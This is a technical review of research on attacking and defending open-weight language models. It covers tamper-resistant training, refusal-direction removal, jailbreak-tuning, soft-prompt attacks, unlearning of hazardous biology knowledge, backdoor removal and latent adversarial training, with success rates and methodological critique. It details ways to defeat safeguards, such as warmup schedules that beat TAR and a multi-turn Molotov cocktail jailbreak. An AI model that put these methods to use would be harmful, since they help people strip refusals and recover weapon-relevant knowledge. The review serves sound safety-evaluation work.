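Qi and colleagues also found that the TAR model's gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning. They suspect that some attacks had failed because the resulting updates damaged the model before it could learn anything. They therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, instead of 30, and lowered it again afterwards. With a full learning rate of 0.00002, the first step would use 0.0000002. The loss now fell smoothly, and the attack consistently restored most of the model's score, so TAR had made the gradient hard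 to use at first but hadn't prevented the attack.

An even smaller change got past the defense in an earlier release of the same model. Qi and colleagues put the test questions in the model's normal chat format and read its answers from the full reply, instead of comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. The score rose from about 25% to more than 45% with no change to the weights. The developers' updated release no longer had this weakness but often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions.

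### How a defence can slow training without changing the model

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, explain many of these defences as ways of slowing an optimiser down. The speed of gradient descent depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the slope changes. Take a loss with two parameters:

ℒ = ½u² + ½ · 10,000v²

A step of size η multiplies u by 1 − η and v by 1 − 10,000η. If η is above 0.0002, v grows with every step and the training diverges. At 0.0001, v reaches its best value in one step, but u needs about 6,900 steps to get halfway there. If both curvatures were 1, the best point would be the same, but a step of size 1 would reach it in one step.

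Rosati and colleagues built a defence on this principle. It stretches selected directions of a weight matrix, then adds a layer that shrinks them back by the same factor. This makes the curvature much larger, so fine-tuning needs tiny steps. The model's outputs don't change, so every attack prompt that worked before still works. The researchers also prove that an attacker who knows enough about a defence of this type can restore fast training, and that doing so increases the model's size only linearly.

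Their tests of earlier defences show how much a verdict can depend on the learning rate. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fine-tuned defended models to recover the same kind of biology knowledge:

| Defence | Score before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 63.8% after about 66 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 62.7% after 30 steps |

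A tester who tried only the lower learning rate would conclude that TAR works. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard even with hundreds of steps, but how far a run can move the weights also depends on the size of each step. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough measure of that distance. The result is 0.00051 for the long TAR run and 0.00066 for the short one, so the long run, which failed, may have moved the weights less despite taking almost eight times as many steps. This could partly explain TAR's success at the lower rate.

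### Removing a refusal direction from defended models

An attacker can avoid the problem of hindered gradients by using an attack that doesn't need gradients. Kuo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TAR and with SEAM, then removed a refusal direction from one layer at a time. They tried all 32 layers at three strengths, for 96 edited models in total. They counted a request as successful if a judge model classed an answer from any of the 96 as harmful.

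This best-of-96 scoring makes a large difference. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer to a given request, 96 edits would produce at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or 62%. Kuo and colleagues therefore also report smaller budgets. On requests from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, the success rates were:

| Defence | No attack | One random edit | One edit chosen on other requests | Ten edits chosen on other requests | Best of 96 |
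|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 2% | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |

Without either defence, the success rate rose from 13% with no attack to 85% with the best of 96 attempts. SEAM clearly fails, since a single well-chosen edit gets harmful answers to 58% of requests. The evidence against TAR is weaker, because one chosen edit adds only a percentage point and most of the rise to 26% comes from making many attempts. A fairer baseline would also give the unedited TAR model 96 attempts, with some randomness in its replies. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%.

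The paper gives two conflicting figures, 33% and 77%, for the best of the 96 attacks against TAR on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The BeaverTails figures are consistent, so they are safer to rely on.

Combining attacks did not always help either. When Kuo and colleagues added a prefilled opening to the edited models on AdvBench, a third collection, the success rate fell from 96% to 88% against SEAM and from 62% to 43% against TAR. Being able to prefill a reply can't lower an attacker's best possible result, because the attacker can choose not to do it.

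Kuo and colleagues call the removal of a refusal direction an inference-time attack, but they write the edit permanently into the weights, so this version is a weight attack. At the lowest of their three strengths, the edit removes the component along the refusal direction, and at the highest it reverses that component. This attack and fine-tuning are two ways of searching for a weight change at the same level of access, so the result does not show that attacks on activations work better than attacks on weights.

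### Fine-tuning on the same defended models

The main results of Kuo and colleagues don't include fine-tuning, but a later experiment does. It uses the same base model and BeaverTails requests, with a different judge:

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Removing a refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning did worse in every row. The gap was 22 points on the undefended model, 25 with SEAM and 33 with TAR, so the two defences, which are both meant to obstruct fine-tuning, explain only part of it. By simple subtraction, SEAM's effect on gradients accounts for about 2 points of the gap and TAR's for about 10. The rest is probably due to a weak fine-tuning attack. Only 100 of its 1,000 training examples were harmful, and the others came from a harmless film-review classification task. If best-of-96 scoring applied here too,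 it would also have widened the gap.

Such results depend heavily on the set-up. Against TAR, removing a refusal direction succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests in the main experiment and on 83% in this one. The two experiments used different judges, which may explain part of the difference, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Kuo and colleagues also trained the undefended model to keep refusing after someone removes a refusal direction. This lowered that attack's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 76.8% of requests and so became the stronger attack. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the defence, even when all of them act on the weights.

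Other work from 2026 suggests that the problem extends beyond one group's experiments. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and a small Llama model with a self-destructive defence. Removing refusal directions substantially increased harmful replies, as did combining malicious system prompts with prefilling. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares newer models, such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, with their predecessors and concludes that removing refusals has not become uniformly harder.

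### Tuning each attack before comparing it

The comparisons so far mostly use only one or two settings of each attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to evaluate fine-tuning attacks more fairly. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight of the attacks were forms of fine-tuning, including two that trained on harmless text, and the ninth was a soft prompt.

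The researchers ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack. An automatic search varied the learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001 and the length of training between 16 and 1,024 steps, among other settings. A scoring system called StrongREJECT graded replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers kept the highest-scoring trial in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

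This limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant but of little use to someone seeking help with a dangerous task. Without the limit, the highest-scoring fine-tuning run on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

The most effective attack on average was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that include a jailbreak. In this version, each request asked for uncensored output for educational purposes, and each reply began with a warning. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning on harmful examples and 0.81 for LoRA. Full fine-tuning can make every change that LoRA can, but it averaged only 0.01 higher. The jailbreak-tuning attack also used LoRA and averaged 0.03 higher than ordinary LoRA, so the choice of training examples mattered more here than the number of weights the attacker could change.

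Jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only this attack, because it had the best average, would have missed the worst result on the other seven.

Whether the base version of a model scored higher than the version with further training also varied by family. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B scored 0.76, while its base version, which had not been through the later stages of training, scored 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the versions trained to follow instructions generally scored higher than the base versions, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. At 8 billion, both versions refused equally often after the attacks, but the instruction-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. A model can therefore score low because it is less capable rather than because it is harder to attack.

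Hossain and colleagues also varied the attacker's budget. Their weakened LoRA attack took at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. They tuned the settings of Booster, a defence that trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect, against this attack, and the score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model in this experiment scored at least 0.82, so testing only with the smaller budget would have overstated how well Booster works.

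The soft prompt had only mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the reverse of what Schwinn and colleagues found on Llama 2. But Hossain and colleagues tried only one soft prompt setting, with 20 vectors and 100 steps, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. For fine-tuning, they used the best of 40 trials. In the Llama 2 experiment, fine-tuning got 50 iterations and the soft prompt got up to 90. Each study gave the winning attack more chances, so together they don't establish which level of access is stronger in practice. Giving the soft prompt the same 40 trials would take about as much compute as 300 fine-tuning runs for each model tested.

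## Whether tampering results predict what prompts can do

Che and colleagues ran tampering attacks and prompt attacks on 65 versions of one model to find out whether versions that do badly under tampering also do badly under prompts.

### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used eight unlearning methods and saved eight checkpoints (copies of the weights taken at regular intervals during training) for each. They also included a TAR model that its developers had released, for a total of 65 models.

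ELM trains the model to write about the subject like someone who doesn't know it. RMU disturbs the activations that hazardous text produces, and representation rerouting (RR) turns them perpendicular to their original direction. The training data also included Wikipedia text to preserve the model's other abilities.

The researchers tested each model on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions where random guessing scores about 25%. They then ran the five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks described earlier, all in universal form, and recorded how much each one raised the score.

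A model can also score 25% because it can no longer answer anything. To penalise this, Che and colleagues computed an unlearning score:

unlearning score = [(K − K′) − (U − U′)] / (K − 0.25)

K and K′ are the WMDP-Bio scores before and after unlearning, and U and U′ are the corresponding measures of general usefulness. Half of U comes from MT-Bench, which grades long answers and so detects loss of fluency. MMLU and AGIEval, two multiple-choice tests, contribute a quarter each. A model that forgot the whole subject and nothing else would score 1. RR, for example, lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.26 and usefulness only from about 0.65 to 0.64, which gives (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96.

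The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and for the best checkpoint of five of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

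Tampering raised the scores of RR and RepNoise by 40 and 36 points, although testing with prompts alone would suggest that both methods had removed the knowledge almost completely. On six of the eight methods, a single gradient step of fine-tuning on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points, though such training might also teach the model something new. TAR resisted tampering best, but its usefulness fell from 0.65 to 0.27.

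### How much the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues measured how much each of 11 attacks raised each model's score. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few combinations of the attacks that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation, which they take as a sign that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

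The 89% is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis did not put the attacks on a common scale, so those with the most variable results dominate it. Suppose the standard deviation across models was 15 points for two fine-tuning attacks and 3 points for each of the other nine attacks. The two fine-tuning attacks would account for 85% of the variance (2 × 15² out of 2 × 15² + 9 × 3², or 450 out of 531), even if the results of different attacks were uncorrelated. In the actual data, the first component mainly separates harmful fine-tuning from the other attacks, which fits this explanation.

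Correlations between pairs of attacks are more direct evidence. The prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. Embedding perturbations, activation attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning also correlated positively with the prompt attacks, although correlations involving tampering were generally weaker. Che and colleagues do not include harmful fine-tuning among the attacks they recommend for this purpose.

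Some of the correlation may come from the way the researchers made the models. A checkpoint that still scores 66% can gain only 4 points before it returns to the original model's level, while one that scores 26% can gain 44. Checkpoints from early in training would show small rises under every attack, and this alone could produce a correlation between attacks that work in unrelated ways. Che and colleagues reduce the problem by weighting each model by its unlearning score, so checkpoints that have forgotten little count for little. They also warn that the 65 models are not independent and don't treat their very small p-values as formal tests.

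### A new attack and a new test

The prompt attacks in this comparison stand in for attacks that nobody has invented yet. For a stricter check, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contributed its own prompt attack and kept it secret from the researchers outside the institute. The results of pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with this attack's success, but less strongly than before.

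The institute also had its own test of hazardous biology knowledge. Across the models, scores on this test and WMDP-Bio correlated at 0.64, so WMDP-Bio accounted for about 41% of the variation (0.64²). Che and colleagues found that most tampering results on WMDP-Bio could not predict the remaining variation, with pruning and benign fine-tuning again the exceptions. Tampering results therefore seem more useful for predicting how well a new attack will work on the same questions than how a model will do on different questions.

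A tester who has already run several prompt attacks also needs to know whether tampering adds useful information. Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict the worst result under any prompt attack from the results of a few chosen attacks. They held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time and tested the regression on those models. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from r = 0.77 for prompt attacks alone to r = 0.83 when the set could include tampering attacks. The share of variation explained (r²) rose from 59% to 69%.

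The comparison favours tampering in one respect. It compares the best group of prompt attacks with the best group drawn from prompt and tampering attacks together. Five prompt attacks can form 5 groups of four predictors, and adding six tampering attacks raises that to 330. Those 330 include the original 5, so the best of them could not have done worse.

In another respect, the comparison favours prompts. The worst prompt result, which the regression was meant to predict, could come from one of the attacks used as predictors. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, also had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, and a new attack may resemble them much less. Che and colleagues therefore think their experiment understates the value of tampering. It's not clear which of the two biases is larger. When the researchers tried to predict the average prompt result instead of the worst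 one, adding tampering attacks gave no consistent improvement.

### Ranking models and estimating the worst case

Che and colleagues call harmful fine-tuning a conservative estimate of what prompts can do, meaning that it is more likely to be too high than too low. They base this on the better of two attacks, LoRA and full fine-tuning, for each model. That attack did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's secret attack on 60.

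An attack can give a conservative estimate without predicting which models are weakest, and the reverse is also possible. In this invented example, the numbers are rises in score:

| Model | Best prompt attack | Pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 33 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 37 |

Pruning ranks the models perfectly but always gives half the true figure. A tester who had learned this ratio from other models could double the result. Fine-tuning never underestimates the figure, but it would rank A as the weakest model, although A is the strongest against prompts. Tampering similarly reversed the ranking of two of the real models. It raised RR's score by 40 points and RMU's by 31, which suggests that RMU is safer, but the best prompt attack gained only 2 points on RR and 8 on RMU.

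Overestimating what prompts can do is easy, since swapping in a model that knew all the answers would do it every time. A conservative estimate reassures a tester only when it is low, and for most of the unlearning methods the estimate from tampering was very high. On RR, the best tampering attack gained 20 times as much as the best prompt attack.

The result for 64 out of 65 models is an observed regularity, not a bound, because a short fine-tuning run can miss the worst weights it could reach. The 65 models also come from only eight methods, and a tester will often want to know about a new one. Even if fine-tuning had come out ahead for all eight, and the eight were a random sample of possible methods, it might still fall short for up to 31% of new methods at the usual 5% threshold (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

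The original model, which is not one of the 65, is a counterexample. The best prompt attack raised its score to 75%, and the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. Nobody had trained this model to suppress knowledge, so tampering had little to restore, but a well-chosen prompt apparently helped it use the knowledge it had.

### Jailbreaks and longer conversations

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusal instead of unlearning. They attacked nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything, and graded the replies with StrongREJECT.

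Three components explained 96% of the variation this time, which is less impressive with only nine models. On eight of them, the better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was the model trained to comply, which again had nothing for fine-tuning to restore. The researchers found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

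The five prompt attacks each used a single message. The researchers also tried Cascade, a secret attack from the testing company Haize Labs that uses several turns of conversation. Tampering results correlated with Cascade's success, but tampering generally did not do better. A tester who treated the tampering results as the worst case would therefore have underestimated the strongest prompt attack in the experiment.

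Other work also suggests that results from a few known prompt attacks imperfectly predict what future ones can do. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) compared attacks on several unlearned models, and an improved version of GCG usually recovered the most knowledge. But on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, unlearned with ELM, GCG raised the biology score from 26.6% to 49.3%, while a multi-turn attack called Crescendo raised it to 54.1%. Testing only single-message attacks would have put the worst case for that model about 5 points too low.

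The regularity may also weaken once developers train models to pass the fine-tuning test. Most of the eight unlearning methods did not include training against fine-tuning. The defences that Kuo and colleagues studied did include it, but they still failed against prefilling, which is close to a hard prompt.

### Evidence from other models

Che and colleagues used only versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and acknowledge that other models may behave differently. The closest follow-ups extend parts of their work but do not repeat the comparison.

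Hossain and colleagues attacked models from several families, including two larger ones. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Larger models are open to tampering too. The study included no prompt attacks, so it cannot show whether tampering results predict prompt results on these models.

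It does show a problem with using strong attacks to rank models. Before tampering, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and its base version 0.31. Afterwards, every undefended model with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. If an attack succeeds almost equally on every model, its results can't predict which models are weaker against prompts. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports the same pattern for an embedding perturbation, whose success rate hardly varied across four models, while those of GCG, BEAST and a soft-prompt attack varied much more. Pruning and benign fine-tuning may have been better predictors partly because they are weak enough for models' results to differ.

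The closest evidence on large closed models compares jailbreaks rather than models. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better when the attacker fine-tuned the model on them, though they caution that they had few data points. Their result suggests a link between the two kinds of weakness, but a tester could not use it to predict from a model's fine-tuning results how well it would resist jailbreak prompts.

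*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered hazardous material out of the training data instead of training a finished model to forget it. The resulting models appear to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Che and colleagues used comparatively short fine-tuning runs, and nobody has shown that runs of that length would still work as well as the best prompts on a model trained on filtered data.

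### The nearest words to a soft prompt

Comparisons across models give a tester only a rough idea of how likely a failure is. To find out whether a hard prompt can cause a particular failure, the tester could try to turn the tampering attack into text. Soft prompts are the most obvious candidates because they enter the network at the same place as words.

The simplest translation replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained soft prompts to solve a task while staying close to a text of the researchers' choice, by minimising

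ℒ(S) + γ · ‖S − E‖² / k

Here ℒ(S) is the loss on the task with soft prompt S, E holds the embeddings of the chosen text, k is the number of tokens, and γ sets how strongly the second term pulls S towards the text. The experiments used GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks. The 62 chosen texts were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences.

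On average, the nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on four of the five tasks, while accuracy fell by no more than about 2% compared with an unrestricted soft prompt. On the fifth, the overlap was 86%. One soft prompt sorted film reviews into five grades with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as the unrestricted average of 50.3%, although its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% whether the chosen text described the task correctly or was irrelevant to it.

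This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest token. In the three-token model with embeddings −1, 0 and 1, every input between −0.5 and 0.5 has 0 as its nearest token, but the outputs range from 0 to 0.5. In a deep network, small differences between vectors that share a nearest token can have much larger effects. Khashabi and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy on one task shrank as models grew, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Very short texts were harder to match, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

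The result also affects methods that search for a soft prompt and reward it for having readable nearest tokens. Such a search can find vectors that do the task but whose nearest tokens form fluent text unrelated to it. If a tester rounds a successful soft prompt to its nearest tokens and the resulting text does nothing, they have learned only that this one text fails.

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. Khashabi and colleagues kept their soft prompts close to a chosen text by adding a term to the loss. The two results are compatible, because useful soft prompts can exist near ordinary words even if training does not usually produce them there. Bailey and colleagues conclude that comparing soft prompts directly with words may be misleading.

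### Translating soft prompts into working text

More recent methods ask a model to describe the soft prompt in words. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a small study of Google's Gemma 3 4B, trained four vectors to have the same effect as the instruction "Be concise." The vectors removed 97% of the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction. One of their nearest tokens was "London", and the model described them only vaguely.

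The study then trained the vectors inside sentences such as "Be ___." and "You should ___." These vectors removed 99% of the difference, and the model first described them as "Be concise." Their activations in the middle of the network also looked much more like those of ordinary text. The placement of a soft prompt during training can therefore affect how easily someone can turn it into words, so a tester who wants to end up with text has reason to account for placement in the search.

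The same study trained soft prompts to imitate activation steering that made the model write like a brooding literary narrator. The ordinary soft prompt removed 76% of the difference between the steered and unsteered model, and the one trained inside sentences removed 66%. For the latter, the model suggested text such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard". Mishra and colleagues had failed to reproduce steered replies with soft prompts, so the outcome seems to depend on the model, the kind of steering and the standard of success. The study compared styles and internal features but did not measure how closely the suggested texts reproduced the steered behaviour.

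In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate soft prompts into text and tested the translations as prompts. They collected several hundred language tasks with written instructions and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce the instructions from the vectors. For each new task, they generated ten translations, kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples, and tested it on other examples.

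They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and the translations 0.22, so the translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT, an earlier method that makes the model describe its own soft prompts, kept 13%. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, and 25% did at least as well as human-written instructions.

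Poor translation does not explain most of the drop from 0.7 to 0.22, because even the human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. A soft prompt trained on 450 examples can pick up details that a short description leaves out, such as the exact form of the expected answers. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that their translator learned to describe what a task is, but not how to solve it. The translated texts worked on GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, without a loss in performance, whereas soft prompts do not normally transfer between models.

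These success rates concern ordinary tasks with known descriptions, so they do not show what share of attacks would still work after translation. An attack may depend on details that no short description captures. But translation has worked for some attacks. *LARGO* (2025) optimised vectors to cause a jailbreak, had the model translate them into readable text, and repeated the process until the text itself worked. When this succeeds, the tester has a hard prompt and knows that the failure is not a false positive.

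## Whether training against activation attacks protects against prompts

A developer can train a model to behave well under an activation attack without turning the attack into text. Jermyn proposed this, hoping the model would then also behave well on inputs nobody had thought to test. Researchers have since tried it on real models, and the results depend heavily on which prompts they test.

### Two versions of the training objective

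Adversarial training alternates between using an attack to find the change that most damages the model's answer and updating the weights so that the model answers well despite that change.

To write this down, split the network at one layer. Let f be the part below, which turns the input embeddings x into activations, and g the part above, which turns activations into an output. If y is the answer the developer wants, the objectives for input-space training and latent adversarial training (LAT) are

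input-space: min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℒ(g(f(x + δ)), y) ]

latent: min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℒ(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The sum runs over the training examples, and projected gradient descent finds a separate offset δ for each one. The objectives differ only in where the attack adds δ.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* predicts that the latent version will transfer better because deeper layers represent concepts more compactly and abstractly. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply whenever a certain activation exceeds 3. The training prompts raise it to at most 1 and input-space attacks to at most 2, so the failure never appears during training. An attack that can add 2.5 to the activation itself can raise it from 1 to 3.5. The developer can then train the failure away without knowing which prompt would have caused it.

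The paper also notes that some of the activations these attacks produce match no real input. Covering failures that the developer has not found means including these activations, even though training on them may be wasted effort.

### Training without knowing the failure

The paper's stated aim is to make models withstand failures that developers did not foresee, including jailbreaks and trojans, rather than to stop an attacker who can edit activations. A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted trigger that makes the model misbehave.

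The researchers planted trojans in three kinds of model, then trained each model further on clean data. They compared LAT with input-space training and with random offsets to the activations. Attack size and training length affected the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, so the researchers drew a curve through each method's best trade-offs and compared the areas under the curves.

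The image experiments used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, with eight trojans and 18 kinds of attack not used in any of the training. LAT improved the area by 68% more than input-space training did for both the new attacks and trojans triggered by a patch on the image, and by 1.5% more for trojans triggered by a natural feature. Most input-space runs left the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

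The gains on text were much smaller. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and attacked layer 3 of 24. LAT's advantage in area was 1.1% on human-written adversarial texts and 1.0% on trojans.

For text generation, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, with eight trojans, and then tried to make it forget the undesirable text. On the BeaverTails dataset, LAT was better than embedding-space training at removing undesirable text but worse at removing trojans. On Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected replies, LAT was better at removing the same trojans. With some settings, all three methods (LAT, embedding-space training and random offsets) strengthened a trojan.

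These experiments support transfer for images but provide little evidence about chat models. The text generation tests measured the probability the model assigned to certain texts, and the researchers did not try any jailbreaks.

### Training against a known kind of failure

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks. In this version, the attack steers the model towards a specific harmful reply. Training then makes a refusal more probable and the harmful reply less probable while the offset is applied. The developer needs examples of harmful replies, but not of jailbreak prompts. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary conversations without an attack.

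They compared this with refusal training, which uses the same harmful requests and replies but no attack. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rates were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
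| Many examples with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The training used none of these attacks, so the results are direct evidence that the protection transfers to text attacks. They do not show how much the latent attacks contributed, because the training in the last column also included embedding attacks. On Llama-2-7B-chat, refusal training with embedding attacks alone cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness, but embedding attacks alone had left little room for improvement.

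Training against an untargeted attack, which only pushed the model away from refusing, protected about as well as targeted training against most prompts but much worse against GCG and prefilling. The model trained against the targeted attack still had weaknesses. The researchers found by hand that they could get past its defenses by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails and then requesting instructions.

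The main baseline was R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. On Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT matched or outperformed R2D2 on all but one measure while using over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes. The reduction in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many can run in parallel.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful replies when a prompt contained a secret keyword. They knew roughly what the harmful replies looked like, but not the keyword. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. With the keyword "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the original model's replies scored −10.1. Ordinary training to prefer harmless replies raised this to −4.3, and adding LAT raised it to 2.5. LAT succeeded on all five models, whereas ordinary training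 made one backdoor stronger.

This is close to the defense Christiano wanted against a trigger that no tester can find. But it requires the developer to know what kind of failure to look for, which the untargeted experiments did not assume.

The researchers added LAT to an unlearning method that trains Zephyr-7B to make hazardous biology text improbable. The plain method lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 62.5% to 37.4%, and the version with LAT lowered it to 26.9%. Fine-tuning on the same two passages for up to 20 steps then raised the scores to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across the unlearning methods tested, this attack closed 75% of the gap to the original model when LAT was not used and 60% when it was. Training against activation attacks therefore gave only modest protection against a weight attack.

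### From embedding attacks to text

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used continuous adversarial training (CAT), which attacks only the embeddings. CAT shifts the embeddings of a harmful request to make a harmful reply more likely, then trains the model to refuse. One attack takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for a GCG attack in R2D2.

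Training with CAT made each of five models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, more robust on average to GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks. PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models. Phi-3-Mini resisted all the attacks on 40 test requests when trained with CAPO, a variant of CAT that penalises drift from the original model.

Running CAPO on the Gemma model without the embedding attack did not improve the model's robustness. The protection therefore came from the attack and not just from extra training on refusals.

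Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the first to estimate the second. The evidence is thin because their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. With four data points, the p-value of a correlation r is exactly 1 − |r|.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes the transfer mathematically in simplified transformers, which lack the usual nonlinear parts and learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. A bound on their error under suffix attacks falls as the embedding attacks used in training get larger. Transfer from embeddings to inputs is therefore possible in principle, but chat models and jailbreaks are much more complicated.

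### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested these defences with a newer kind of prompt. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to take a harmful reply and write prompts that might naturally come before it. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including against their own defence, DAT, which adds such prompts to CAT.

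| Attack | No defence | CAT | Targeted LAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 15% | 8% |
| Random variations of the request | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts from the diffusion model | 98% | 88% | 94% | 32% |

CAT and LAT gave strong protection against optimised suffixes and random variations, but very little against fluent prompts that fit the harmful reply. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues put no cap on the size of the embedding attack, so in principle it could turn a training request into any other text of the same length. But it took only a limited number of gradient steps from a fixed set of requests, and nothing directed those steps towards natural sentences.

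Training on the diffusion model's prompts without embedding attacks had the opposite weakness. Those prompts then succeeded on only 23% of requests, but random variations succeeded on 88%. Training on embedding attacks and training on text prompts seem to address different failures, so a developer would want to do both.

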